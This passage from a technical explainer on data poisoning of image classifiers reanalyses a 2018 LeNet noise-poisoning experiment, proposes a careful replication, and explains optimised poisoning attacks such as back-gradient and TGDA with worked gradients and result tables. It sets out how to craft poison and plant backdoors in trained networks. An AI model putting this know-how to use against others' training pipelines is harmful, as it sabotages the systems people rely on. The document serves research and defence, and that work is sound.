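The added samples were also repeats of the same digits, so each image appeared about a hundred times with conflicting labels, and no network can memorise all of those labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a smaller test with 2,500 clean digits Rolnick and colleagues got the same accuracy with fresh images as with repeats. They tried four learning rates at each noise level and reported the best result. A victim who doesn't know about the poison would probably keep the usual learning rate and get lower accuracy.

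### Noise in the images

Two kinds of image noise are common. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces each pixel with probability $p$, with white and black equally likely. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) used $\sigma$ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and $p$ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 as mild, moderate and strong settings. *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields* (2018) applied salt-and-pepper noise to between 10% and 50% of pixels in MNIST images, but it did so to test the networks, not to poison their training.

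The strength of noise with a given $\sigma$ depends on the pixel scale. If black is 0 and white is 1, $\sigma=0.3$ is heavy noise. Many programs first divide MNIST pixels by their standard deviation of 0.3081, and noise with $\sigma=0.3$ added after that step has a $\sigma$ of only about 0.09 on the original scale. Salt-and-pepper noise on MNIST shows up mainly as white specks, because most of each picture is black background, where replacing a pixel with black changes nothing.

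A noisy 7 labelled "7" is still a correct example. For small $\sigma$, averaging the loss over Gaussian noise gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x+\varepsilon;\theta),y\big)\approx \ell\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_j^2},$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th pixel. The second term is large when the loss rises steeply around a training image. Reducing it makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, which is the purpose of data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of images. The distorted digits added to LeNet-5's training set worked in a similar way. Augmentation normally uses new noise in every pass, while an attacker's noise is fixed, so a network could in principle memorise the specks as well.

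Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues measured how corrupted training images affect accuracy on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer convolutional network. They added noise to between 0% and 100% of the training images, left the labels correct and trained the network ten times at each percentage. With salt-and-pepper noise on 5% of pixels, accuracy on clean test images stayed around 92%, however many training images were noisy. With noise on 20% of pixels, it fell to about 91%. On test images with noise on 20% of pixels, a network trained only on clean images scored about 25%, while one trained with that noise in 10% to 20% of its images scored about 91%. An attacker who corrupts photographs this way would barely lower clean accuracy and would make the network much better at classifying noisy images. Blurring did more damage than noise. At the two stronger blur settings, clean accuracy dropped sharply as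 the share of blurred training images rose.

Noise could reduce accuracy more or less on digits than on CIFAR-10 photographs. A digit is simpler, so more of it survives the same noise, but its strokes are only a few pixels wide and specks can look like parts of them. The 2018 LeNet experiment is a more direct test because it used noisy digits.

Noise in correctly labeled images is harmful when it hides the features that the network needs to classify clean images. When each pixel is replaced with probability $p=0.05$, 28% of LeNet's 5 by 5 windows contain no replaced pixels. At $p=0.2$, only 0.4% do, so the first layer must detect strokes among replaced pixels almost everywhere. The network can still learn clean strokes if some training images are clean, but if all of them are noisy, the clean test digits will be unlike the images it was trained on.

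Adding images of pure noise to the training set is almost harmless if the clean images remain. Rolnick and colleagues added up to ten images of random pixels with random labels for each CIFAR-10 photograph, and accuracy didn't fall. Mislabelled photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, did half as much damage as mislabelled photographs from CIFAR-10 itself. A wrong label does more harm when its image resembles the test images. Adding heavy pixel noise to images with flipped labels can therefore make an attack weaker than flipping the labels alone.

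### What a tester has to specify

"30% noise" could describe at least four different experiments on MNIST:

- **Share of images.** The tester adds noise to 18,000 of the 60,000 training images.
- **Intensity.** The tester replaces 30% of the pixels in each image, about 235 out of 784.
- **Noise type.** The tester adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ to every pixel.
- **Labels.** The tester redraws 30% of the labels. If the draw includes all ten digits, only 27% end up wrong.

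Researchers should also report the share of images corrupted separately from the intensity of corruption in each image. Replacing 30% of the pixels in 30% of the images changes as many pixels as replacing 9% in all of them, but the first leaves 42,000 clean digits and the second leaves none. When labels are corrupted, researchers should state whether the wrong labels are uniform or follow a fixed rule, since the threshold is 0.9 for uniform labels and 0.5 for a fixed rule. They should also report clean accuracy after every pass through the training data, because flipping 40% of the labels lowered the accuracy of Baygorrea and Gomes's network by 2 points early in training and by 33 at the end.

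## The 2018 LeNet experiment: replacing images against adding them

In *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (2018), Khalid, Hanif and colleagues report that replacing 2,100 MNIST digits with noisy ones hurt LeNet more than adding 2,100 noisy digits to the full set. They put the effect on accuracy at 1.8% for replacement and 1.3% for addition. Addition should do less harm because it keeps every clean image in the training set, but this should make a difference of only about three test images in 10,000, while the reported gap is about fifty.

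### Outsourced training

Khalid and colleagues follow a neural network from training to its use in a product and ask who could tamper with it on the way. They name four parties:

- **Cloud platforms** rent out the computers that do the training. A dishonest platform can alter the training data or the network. Even on an honest one, another client may intercept the traffic and steal or change the network.
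- **IP providers** (the letters stand for intellectual property) develop the network. They can poison the training data too, and they control some settings that a cloud platform can't reach.
- **Manufacturers** build the hardware that runs the trained network. They can add malicious circuits, or steal the network by measuring side effects of its operation such as power consumption.
- **Users** can attempt the same theft on the finished product. An attacker at this stage can also alter the inputs.

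Each party is either trustworthy or not, which gives $2^4=16$ combinations. Leaving out the one in which everybody is honest, the paper counts 15 possible threat models. The LeNet experiment fits those with a dishonest cloud platform or IP provider, since these two can change the training data. (The paper's proposed countermeasures include encrypting the data and having several platforms train the same network.)

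Since the delivered network has to pass the customer's test, Khalid and colleagues asked how much noise, in how many samples, would cause wrong answers while test accuracy stayed high. They call this aim "random misclassification", meaning that the attacker accepts any wrong answer. It fits neither of the usual categories well, because indiscriminate attackers want to lower clean accuracy and backdoor attackers choose the wrong answer in advance.

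### The sweep and the comparison

In the first experiment, Khalid and colleagues varied the amount of poison by putting salt-and-pepper or Gaussian noise, at several intensities, into 1% to 40% of the MNIST samples before training LeNet on them. They plot the results but quote only one number. With the lowest setting of salt-and-pepper noise in 1% of the samples (700 images), LeNet's top-1 error, or test error, was 0.8%, which they considered too high to pass a customer's test.

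This led them to propose a second kind of attack, which adds noisy samples without changing the originals. To compare the two, they trained one LeNet on MNIST with 2,100 samples made noisy and another with 2,100 noisy samples added. Both used salt-and-pepper noise. Both networks misclassified a noisy 0 as an 8, and the effects on accuracy were the 1.8% and 1.3% already quoted.

They repeated the comparison with VGGNet, a deeper convolutional network, on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a set of photographs of road signs. Here they report that the impact of addition on accuracy was "20% less" than that of replacement. There are at least three ways to read this:

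- The reduction could be relative, for example from 5 points to 4. On LeNet, 1.3 is 28% less than 1.8, so the two results would be similar.
- It could be 20 percentage points. Replacement must then have cost at least 20 points, which is hard to believe of noise in a few per cent of the images. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues lost about one point on CIFAR-10 with salt-and-pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels.
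- It could concern confidence. Khalid and colleagues refer for this result to the network's "output distribution", the probabilities it gives to the different signs, and these may belong to a single picture.

The paper describes the noise in this test as "4% Salt & pepper noise", which could mean 4% of the images or 4% of the pixels. The traffic-sign result supports the direction of the LeNet result but can't confirm its size.

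### Why addition should cost less

Let $L_c$ be the average loss on the clean images and $L_p$ the average loss on the poisoned ones. With $N$ original images and $k$ poisoned ones, training minimises

$$\frac{N-k}{N}L_c+\frac{k}{N}L_p\quad\text{(replacement)},\qquad \frac{N}{N+k}L_c+\frac{k}{N+k}L_p\quad\text{(addition)}.$$

Adding poisoned images has two advantages for clean accuracy over replacing clean ones. The poison has a smaller weight in the total loss, and $L_c$ is an average over all $N$ clean images instead of $N-k$. If the added samples are noisy copies of training digits, the clean original of each copy also stays in the training set with its correct label.

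With 2,100 poisoned images and 60,000 originals, though, both advantages are tiny. The poison has a weight of 3.5% under replacement and 3.4% under addition. Replacement leaves 57,900 clean digits. Suppose, as a steep assumption, that test error is inversely proportional to the number of clean training digits. Losing 2,100 of them would then raise LeNet-5's error from 0.95% to

$$0.95\%\times\frac{60{,}000}{57{,}900}\approx 0.98\%,$$

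or about three more misread digits in 10,000. Even this overstates the loss if the noisy digits kept their correct labels and so remained useful examples.

The estimate doesn't change much if all the poison was in one class. The misclassified example was a 0, so suppose all 2,100 noisy samples were 0s. MNIST has about 6,000 training 0s, so replacement would leave about 3,900 clean ones. At a 1% error rate, LeNet misclassifies about ten of the roughly 1,000 test 0s. Under the earlier assumption, replacement would raise that to about fifteen.

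So the loss of clean images explains three to five of the fifty. The rest of the gap must have another cause, such as chance, the test set, or a difference in how the two networks were trained.

The advantage of adding images over replacing them grows with the amount of poison, and 2,100 samples is close to the smallest amount in the sweep. With 24,000 noisy images, replacement would leave 36,000 clean digits, and poison would make up 40% of the training set. Addition would keep all 60,000 clean digits, and poison would make up 29%. Losing the clean digits would alone raise error by 0.6 percentage points if error is inversely proportional to their number, or by 0.3 points if it falls with the square root of their number. Comparing the two methods at this end of the range would have tested the idea much better.

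### What the 3% is a share of

Khalid and colleagues describe 2,100 samples as 3% of MNIST and 700 as 1%. Both percentages are based on a total of 70,000 images, which includes the 10,000 test images. The 2,100 samples are 3.5% of the 60,000 training images. The highest percentage in the sweep, 40% of 70,000, would be 28,000 images, or 47% of the training set.

Most likely, they poisoned only training images but divided by the size of the whole dataset, which would affect only the reported fraction. But if they drew the 2,100 samples from all 70,000 digits, about 300 would have been test digits, and this could affect the comparison in two ways.

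Under replacement, the test set would contain about 300 noisy digits. LeNet would need to misread only one in six of them, beyond its normal errors, to make fifty extra mistakes, and it would make them because the test images were harder, not because the network was worse. Under addition, noisy copies of about 300 test digits would enter the training set and, if correctly labelled, would help the network recognise the same digits in the test. Both faults would make addition look better than replacement, and the first alone could explain the whole gap. The paper doesn't indicate that this happened, but its description of the method doesn't rule it out.

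### Total errors or increases

The three percentages for LeNet could be total test errors or increases over a clean network's error. Khalid and colleagues call the 0.8% a "Top1 error", which suggests a total, but they call the 1.3% and 1.8% the "effect on inference accuracy", which suggests a change. They don't give the clean error of their own LeNet in the text, so the table uses LeNet-5's 0.95%.

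| Poison | Stated figure | Change from 0.95%, if the figure is a total error | Total error, if the figure is an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 samples replaced, weakest noise | 0.8% | −0.15 points | 1.75% |
| 2,100 samples replaced | 1.8% | +0.85 points | 2.75% |
| 2,100 samples added | 1.3% | +0.35 points | 2.25% |

If the figures are totals, the result for 700 samples is no evidence of damage. LeCun and colleagues' best LeNet-5 had the same error, and Papernotes' *LeNet*, a recent summary of their paper, still gives the network's accuracy as 99.2%. It is therefore strange to call that error unacceptable and design a new attack to avoid it. The 1.3% error for addition is also weak evidence of damage, because clean versions of LeNet have errors from about 0.6% to 1.3%. If this network's clean error was 1.3%, adding 2,100 noisy digits did no harm. If it was 0.6%, addition raised the error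 by 0.7 percentage points and replacement raised it by 1.2.

The attack would still make some practical sense on this reading, because a customer who has outsourced the training usually has no clean network to compare with and must rely on the error rates others report for LeNet. An error of 1.3% is within the reported range, but 1.8% is outside it.

If the figures are increases, they are surprisingly large. Mild noise in about one training image in a hundred would have nearly doubled the error. Adding 2,100 noisy digits would have caused 130 extra mistakes on the test set, one for every sixteen poisoned samples. Correctly labelled images with a few specks shouldn't cause that many errors, and such images barely affected clean accuracy in Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests.

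Wrong labels could explain a drop of 1.8 points. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment, flipping 20% of the MNIST labels lowered accuracy by 13 points after 200 passes. If the damage were proportional to the share of wrong labels, 3.5% would lower it by about 2.3 points, which is close. This is only a rough comparison, because their network was much larger than LeNet and had fully memorised the wrong labels. Even so, reading the figures as increases makes most sense if Khalid and colleagues changed the labels as well as the pixels.

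Alternatively, the 0.8% could be a total and the other two figures increases, as the wording suggests. The first result would then show no damage from 700 replaced samples with the weakest noise, and the second would show a loss of 1.8 points from three times as many. The noise in the second experiment could have been much stronger, but the text doesn't give its intensity.

### Could the gap be chance?

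On either reading, the difference between replacement and addition is 0.5 points, or 50 images if the test set had 10,000. Suppose first that the figures are total errors. Treating the two networks' results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.013\times 0.987+0.018\times 0.982}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0017,$$

or 0.17 points. The gap is about 2.9 standard errors, which would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. If the figures are increases over 0.95%, both error rates are higher, and so is the standard error. The gap is then about 2.3 standard errors.

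The two networks presumably read the same test digits, so McNemar's test would be more suitable. If they made 130 and 180 errors and shared $s$ of them, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{50^2}{310-2s}.$$

The value is 8.1 with no shared errors and 16.7 with 80. Networks usually share many of their errors on MNIST because some digits are hard for all of them, so the true value is probably close to 16.7 or above it. The choice of test digits is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

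Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. If Jordan's formula applies, the chance difference between two single runs at these error rates should have a standard deviation of at most 0.17 points, so a gap of 0.5 points would still be unusual. But the formula may not hold for poisoned networks, and Pham and colleagues' LeNet-5 runs differed by up to 1.2 points even with fixed seeds, well over the 0.5-point gap, though on a smaller test set. Khalid and colleagues don't report more than one run of each kind, and a second pair might have given a different result.

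They also don't explain why they compared the two attacks at 3%. If they tried several settings and reported the one with the clearest difference, the calculation above overstates the evidence. A difference of 2.9 standard errors would still be significant at the usual 5% level after correcting for about twelve comparisons.

### What the paper leaves out

The label of the noisy samples is the most important missing detail, because it decides what kind of experiment this was. Three cases are possible:

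- **Correct labels.** The noisy 0s still carry the label 0. Training then pushes the network towards reading noisy 0s correctly, as in data augmentation. Any misread noisy 0 is a failure to learn from the poison.
- **Random wrong labels.** The network gets contradictory answers for noisy digits, but nothing consistent to learn. It could memorise individual samples, and clean accuracy would suffer if it did.
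- **One fixed wrong label.** The noisy 0s all carry the label 8. The noise then works as a trigger, and the experiment is a backdoor attack.

Khalid and colleagues write that the networks misclassified the poisoned sample "with label 0 as 8". The plainest reading is that the sample was labeled 0 and the networks classified it as 8, which would be the first case. But the phrase could also mean that an image of a 0 had been labeled 8.

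Replacement and addition would differ more in the third case. If noisy copies labeled 8 replaced 2,100 of the about 6,000 training 0s, 35% of the images of 0s would have the wrong label. If the copies were added instead, the share would be 26%, because all the original 0s would remain. Both shares are below one half, so a network that couldn't distinguish noisy 0s from clean ones would still classify all of them as 0s, though with more confidence after addition. Since salt-and-pepper noise is easy to detect, a network could also learn to classify clean 0s as 0 and noisy ones as 8.

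The text also omits the length of training, the seeds, and whether the larger training set got more updates. With twenty passes, as in 1998, the 2,100 extra samples would add only 42,000 updates to 1.2 million. The length of training matters more if any labels were wrong, because networks memorise wrong labels late in training. The lowest noise setting is given as "10" without a unit, which could mean ten pixels (1.3% of a digit) or 10% of the pixels (about 78). The only evidence that the attack worked is the misread 0, and there is no success rate over many noisy inputs.

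Later publications by members of the same group don't fill these gaps. Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, describe poisoning with either tailored patches or randomly distributed noise and call both backdoor attacks. The term suits a patch paired with a chosen label, but not random noise on correctly labelled images, where the network has no false rule to learn. They report no LeNet results. The security part of Hanif, Khalid and colleagues' chapter *Robust Computing for Machine Learning-Based Systems* returns to dishonest training services and discusses backdoors, but doesn't mention the comparison between replacing images and adding them.

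Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, cite the 2018 study for attacks and defences that use side effects such as power consumption, not for its poisoning results. For poisoning with random noise they cite a different paper, whose title is about membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. They explain that poisoning works because a trained network usually has dormant neurons, whose weights are too small to affect the output. These neurons can learn from the poison while the rest of the network still handles clean inputs correctly.

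If this explanation is right, a network with enough spare capacity should lose almost no clean accuracy to either attack, and replacing images should reduce accuracy only as much as removing those clean images would. For LeNet, that loss is the three images calculated above. The explanation therefore makes the reported losses harder to understand, unless LeNet has too little spare capacity. It also requires the poison to contain something false for the network to learn, which depends on the labels.

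### One misread digit

A noisy 0 that a poisoned network classifies as an 8 is weak evidence that poisoning caused the error, since networks trained on clean digits also misclassify noisy ones. *MNIST pixel attacks with Pytorch*, a Bytepawn blog post, altered randomly chosen pixels in the test digits and left the training data alone. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the number of altered pixels rose. In the second half of the 2018 paper, Khalid and colleagues added calculated noise, too faint to notice, to a picture of a stop sign, and VGGNet, whose training they hadn't poisoned, classified it as a 60 km/h speed limit. Calculated noise is far more effective than random specks, but both caused errors without any poisoning.

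A single misread digit is limited evidence that poisoning worked. Suppose a clean LeNet misreads 20% of 0s at this level of noise and a successfully poisoned one misreads 60%. A misread 0 is then only three times as likely from the poisoned network as from the clean one. It is even weaker evidence if someone picked it as an illustration because the network had misread it.

Both poisoned networks classified the noisy 0 as an 8, which is slight evidence of a common cause. If each had picked one of the nine wrong digits at random, they would have agreed one time in nine. The cause may be a false label of 8 in both training sets. It may also be the image itself, since white specks across the middle of a 0 can make it look like an 8. In that case, a clean network would probably make the same mistake. Khalid and colleagues also ran an unpoisoned LeNet, but they don't say in the text how it classified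 the noisy 0.

They conclude more broadly that random noise in training samples can be destructive because it lowers the network's confidence or makes it misclassify inputs. They give the example of a car whose collision avoidance fails. The LeNet experiment is weak evidence for this. Accuracy on clean images fell by between 0 and 1.8 percentage points, depending on how one reads the figures, and the network misclassified one noisy image, which might have happened anyway.

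### A replication that would settle it

LeNet trains quickly enough that anyone with a graphics card could repeat the comparison properly. The main addition would be a network trained with 2,100 extra ordinary digits, to separate the effect of the noise from the effect of a larger training set. These digits could come from setting aside 2,100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and treating the remaining 57,900 as the original training set.

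| Training set | Clean digits | Noisy digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 57,900 | 0 | 57,900 |
| Fewer clean digits | 55,800 | 0 | 55,800 |
| Replacement | 55,800 | 2,100 | 57,900 |
| Addition | 57,900 | 2,100 | 60,000 |
| Ordinary addition | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

The difference in accuracy between "addition" and "ordinary addition" is the harm done by noise in a training set of fixed size. The difference between "replacement" and "fewer clean digits" shows whether the noisy samples hurt the network or are merely less useful than the clean ones they replaced. The clean control's accuracy minus that of "fewer clean digits" is the accuracy lost by removing 2,100 digits, which should be about 0.03 points. All five conditions should get the same number of updates, such as 1.2 million, which is between 20 and 21.5 passes through the training set.

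Each noisy training set needs three versions, one for each possible treatment of the labels. In the third version, the noisy samples should all be 0s labelled 8. The experimenter should set the noise as a probability per pixel and run at least two levels, with about 10 and about 78 altered pixels, to cover the most likely meanings of "10". They should add all noise after splitting the digits into training and test sets, so the test set stays clean.

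Ten runs of each network would be enough to check the reported gap. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the difference between two averages of ten has a standard error of 0.04. With a standard deviation of 0.30, closer to what Pham and colleagues' results suggest, the standard error would be 0.13, and a real gap of 0.5 would still be detectable. Each run should use a new seed and a new choice of digits to set aside and to corrupt. Three clean training sets and six noisy ones would require 90 runs per noise level.

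Confirming the predicted gap of 0.03 points would take about 70 runs of each kind, even with the smaller standard deviation. Repeating the comparison with 24,000 noisy digits would take less computation, because the expected gap is ten to twenty times larger. MNIST doesn't have enough spare digits for the "ordinary addition" network at that size, but the 50,000 test digits that Yadav and Bottou recovered could supply them.

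To measure the attack, the experimenter should add fresh noise to all 10,000 test digits and compare each network's errors on them with those of the clean control, including how many noisy 0s are read as 8s. If the noisy training samples had their correct labels, the poisoned networks will probably misread fewer noisy digits than the control, and the procedure would be better described as augmentation than as an attack. If the noisy 0s were labeled 8, the poisoned networks may read most new noisy 0s as 8s while their clean accuracy stays within a few hundredths of a point of the control's. Appending samples would then be an effective way to plant a backdoor.

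## Poison designed to lower accuracy as far as possible

With poison equal to 3% of the training set, flipped labels lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network on MNIST by 0.01 percentage points. Poison tailored to the network using a 2022 attack lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. A 2023 attack lowered it by 5.87 points, or by 9.55 if the poisoned samples could contain pixel values that no real image has.

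### Two nested optimisations

A designed attack takes into account how the victim's training will respond to the poison. Let $D$ be the clean training set, $P$ the poisoned samples and $V$ a validation set, meaning clean images that the attacker keeps aside to measure the damage. The attacker solves

$$\max_{P}\;L_V\big(\theta^*(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_{D\cup P}(\theta).$$

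In the inner problem, the victim trains as usual, minimising the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for poison that makes the resulting weights perform as badly as possible on $V$. The number of poisoned samples is fixed in advance, and most attacks also fix the samples' labels and change only the pixels.

The attacker can improve the poison step by step, much as training improves weights, but needs to know how the validation loss changes with each poisoned pixel. No poisoned image is in $V$, so with fixed weights, changing a poisoned pixel has no effect on the validation loss. The poison acts only through the weights that the victim ends up with:

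$$\frac{dL_V}{dP}=\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dP}.$$

Back-propagation gives the first factor. The second is how far the final weights would move if the victim retrained after a small change to the poison, and it is much harder to compute.

The attack has almost no effect unless the simulated victim is retrained as the poison changes. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) designed poison for a three-layer network. The poison lowered accuracy by 0.02 points when they designed it without updating the simulated victim, and by 1.50 points when the simulated victim took twenty training steps between changes to the poison.

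### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$. The clean training set is nine copies of the point $x=1$, $y=1$, so clean training gives $\theta=1$. The validation loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. The attacker adds one sample with the label $-1$ and chooses its $x$. The victim then minimises

$$F(\theta,x)=\tfrac12\big[9(\theta-1)^2+(\theta x+1)^2\big],\quad\text{which gives}\quad\theta^*=\frac{9-x}{9+x^2}.$$

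If the attacker starts at $x=1$, training ends at $\theta^*=0.8$ and the validation loss is 0.02. At $\theta^*$ the slope of $F$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and it must stay zero when $x$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=-\frac{2\theta x+1}{9+x^2}=-\frac{2.6}{10}=-0.26.$$

The numerator is how much the slope changes with $x$. The denominator is the curvature of the training loss, and the larger it is, the less the weight moves when the data change. The validation loss changes with $\theta$ at a rate of $0.8-1=-0.2$, so it changes with $x$ at a rate of $(-0.2)\times(-0.26)=0.052$. The rate is positive, so the attacker should increase $x$. The validation loss is 0.11 at $x=2$ and 0.22 at $x=3$. It peaks near $x=18.5$, where $\theta^*$ is slightly below zero.

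If $x$ were a pixel value between 0 and 1, the attacker would have to stop at $x=1$, where the validation loss is only 0.02. Limits on pixel values can therefore protect a model even when the attacker chooses the best poison available.

### Computing the gradient for a real model

With many weights, dividing by the curvature becomes multiplying by the inverse of a matrix:

$$\frac{dL_V}{dx}=-\big(\nabla_x\nabla_\theta F\big)\big(\nabla_\theta^2F\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_V.$$

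The Hessian, $\nabla_\theta^2F$, has one row and one column per weight, so for LeNet-5's 60,000 weights it would have 3.6 billion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. This assumption works for convex models, such as the support vector machines that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2012, because every point with zero gradient is a global minimum of their loss. But neural network training usually stops before the gradient is close enough to zero for the formula to apply.

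Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, instead differentiated through a fixed number of simulated training steps. In the one-parameter example, suppose the simulated training starts at $\theta=0.8$ with a learning rate of 0.05. Each step updates the estimate $d$ of $d\theta^*/dx$ by the rule $d\leftarrow0.5d-0.13$. Starting from zero, the estimate is −0.13, −0.195 and −0.228 after the first three steps. After five steps it is −0.252, which is within 4% of the exact −0.26, so a short simulated training run can be enough.

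Differentiating through the training steps normally requires storing the weights after each one. Back-gradient optimisation saves this memory by running training backwards, undoing each update to recover the earlier weights. But Muñoz-González and colleagues still optimised one poisoned sample at a time, which is slow when an attack needs a thousand.

A generator network avoids this. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method against Neural Networks* (2017), Yang and colleagues trained a second network to turn ordinary images into poisoned ones, adjusting its weights according to the victim network's resulting loss on clean data. Once trained, the generator can produce any number of poisoned images. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites later attacks that also use generators.

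Lu and colleagues' 2022 attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), combines a generator with the Hessian formula. It solves the equation $(\nabla_\theta^2F)\,v=\nabla_\theta L_V$ for $v$ with the conjugate gradient method instead of inverting the Hessian. This method needs only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. In the one-parameter example the equation is $10v=-0.2$, so $v=-0.02$, and $-2.6\times(-0.02)$ gives the same 0.052 as before.

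The attack alternates between one update of the generator and twenty training steps of the simulated victim. Lu and colleagues kept the original labels, and they first trained the generator to reproduce its input so that the poison would resemble ordinary digits. Without this initial training, accuracy on their convolutional network fell by 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

### The 2022 comparison

Lu and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into 42,000 for training and 18,000 for validation. They added 1,260 poisoned images, equal to 3% of the training set, and retrained each model from scratch. Their convolutional network was similar to LeNet, with two convolutional layers, pooling and one fully connected layer. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, with the hours needed to design the poison in brackets.

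| Attack | Logistic regression (92.35% clean) | Three-layer network (98.04% clean) | Convolutional network (99.13% clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 (0) | 0.05 (0) | 0.01 (0) |
| Min-max | 2.55 (0.7) | −0.03 (13) | −0.42 (63) |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 (19) | 0.22 (73) | 0.06 (246) |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27) | 0.37 (239) | 0.09 (2,153) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1) | 1.50 (15) | 1.11 (75) |

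Min-max attacks simplify the problem by maximising the victim's training loss instead of its validation loss. This can fail because the training loss includes the poison, so it may rise only because the network fits the poisoned samples badly, while performance on clean digits is unaffected. The improved version also requires the poison to fit a chosen set of bad weights, but it gets those weights by training on many flipped labels, which doesn't produce bad weights in a neural network.

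TGDA made the convolutional network misread 111 more test digits, a difference of more than six standard errors. The back-gradient attack changed the number of errors by nine and the label-flip attack by one, so neither effect is distinguishable from chance. Unexpectedly, the network misread 42 fewer digits after the min-max attack. Lu and colleagues ran the min-max and back-gradient attacks with those attacks' original code instead of their own procedure, so differences in training may explain some of the smaller gaps in the table.

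The reported standard deviation over three runs of TGDA is 0.01 points on the convolutional network, or about one test digit. Accuracy usually varies by more than this when a network is retrained on MNIST in the ordinary way. The three runs may have shared a seed or some other source of variation, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The label-flip baseline has a problem too. The paper gives its rule as $y\leftarrow10-y$, which leaves 5 unchanged and turns 0 into 10, an invalid label. About a fifth of the poisoned samples therefore get either their correct label or an invalid one. The intended rule may have been $9-y$, which works for all ten digits. The mistake hardly matters at 3% poison, because even a correct rule would mislabel only about 3% of each class, far below the threshold of one half that applies when each class gets a fixed wrong label.

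How the false labels were chosen matters more for a second test, in which Lu and colleagues added as many flipped samples as there were clean ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on the three-layer network and 0.07 on the convolutional one. Under a fixed rule, half the labels in most classes would be wrong, and the wrong labels within each class would be identical, so accuracy should have fallen sharply. The result makes sense if Lu and colleagues drew the false labels at random, as Rolnick and colleagues did.

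On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues compared TGDA with MetaPoison, a method for targeted attacks that they adapted to lower overall accuracy. MetaPoison simulates only two training steps, but for 24 networks at once. The poison again made up 3% of the training set, or 1,050 of 35,000 images.

| Attack | Convolutional network (69.44% clean) | ResNet-18 (94.95% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 0.45 (0) | 0.16 (0) |
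| MetaPoison | 1.13 (35) | 2.05 (108) |
| TGDA | 4.29 (42) | 5.54 (162) |

ResNet-18 is a much deeper convolutional network, and TGDA needed eight graphics processors to attack it. On both ResNet-18 and the smaller network, TGDA lowered accuracy by more than the poison fraction, while on all three MNIST models it lowered accuracy by less. (The paper gives the smaller network's accuracy after MetaPoison as 68.14%, which would be a drop of 1.30 points, so one of the two printed figures is wrong.)

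These results assume that the attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. Lu and colleagues also tested poison designed against a substitute model. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost as much as poison made for the three-layer network itself. Poison made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than the 2.79 points from poison made for logistic regression, so TGDA doesn't find the most harmful poison even for the simplest model in the comparison.

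### Why earlier attacks looked stronger

Muñoz-González and colleagues had reported much greater damage on MNIST in 2017, but the model in their tests was logistic regression. Adding up to 60 poisoned digits to a training set of 1,000 almost doubled the error. In another test, they tried to make the model classify 8s as 3s, and adding up to 40 poisoned digits raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

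They also attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, although Goldblum and colleagues describe the method as applied only to a single-layer network. The test was small, with the digits 1, 5 and 6 and ten poisoned samples among 1,000. The error rose only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression rose from 2% to 4.3%. The 2017 paper already suggested that convolutional networks are harder to poison.

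The small training set also made the attacks look stronger. In 2022, Lu and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 1s from 7s, varying the size of the training set while keeping the poison fraction at 3%. Back-gradient poison and the attack on support vector machines by Biggio and colleagues both became less effective as the training set grew.

This effect doesn't appear in the one-parameter example, where 1,000 poisoned samples among 9,000 clean ones would move the weight exactly as far as one among nine. But logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 weights, and 1,000 digits don't provide enough information to determine all of them. The curvature is low for combinations of weights that the clean data barely constrain, and the poison has a large effect on these combinations because its effect is divided by the curvature. A larger training set leaves fewer such combinations, which probably explains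 much of the difference.

Small training sets also made it harder to see how slow the attacks were. Against the convolutional network, back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours, or about 1.7 hours for each of the 1,260 poisoned digits. An attack on 1,000 training digits at the same poison fraction needs only 30 poisoned digits.

### Choosing the bad weights first

An attacker can avoid simulating the victim's training by first choosing a set of bad weights and then looking for poison that makes training stop there. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so the poison's gradient must cancel the gradient of the clean data at the chosen weights:

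$$\nabla L_D(\theta)+\frac{k}{N}\nabla L_P(\theta)=0.$$

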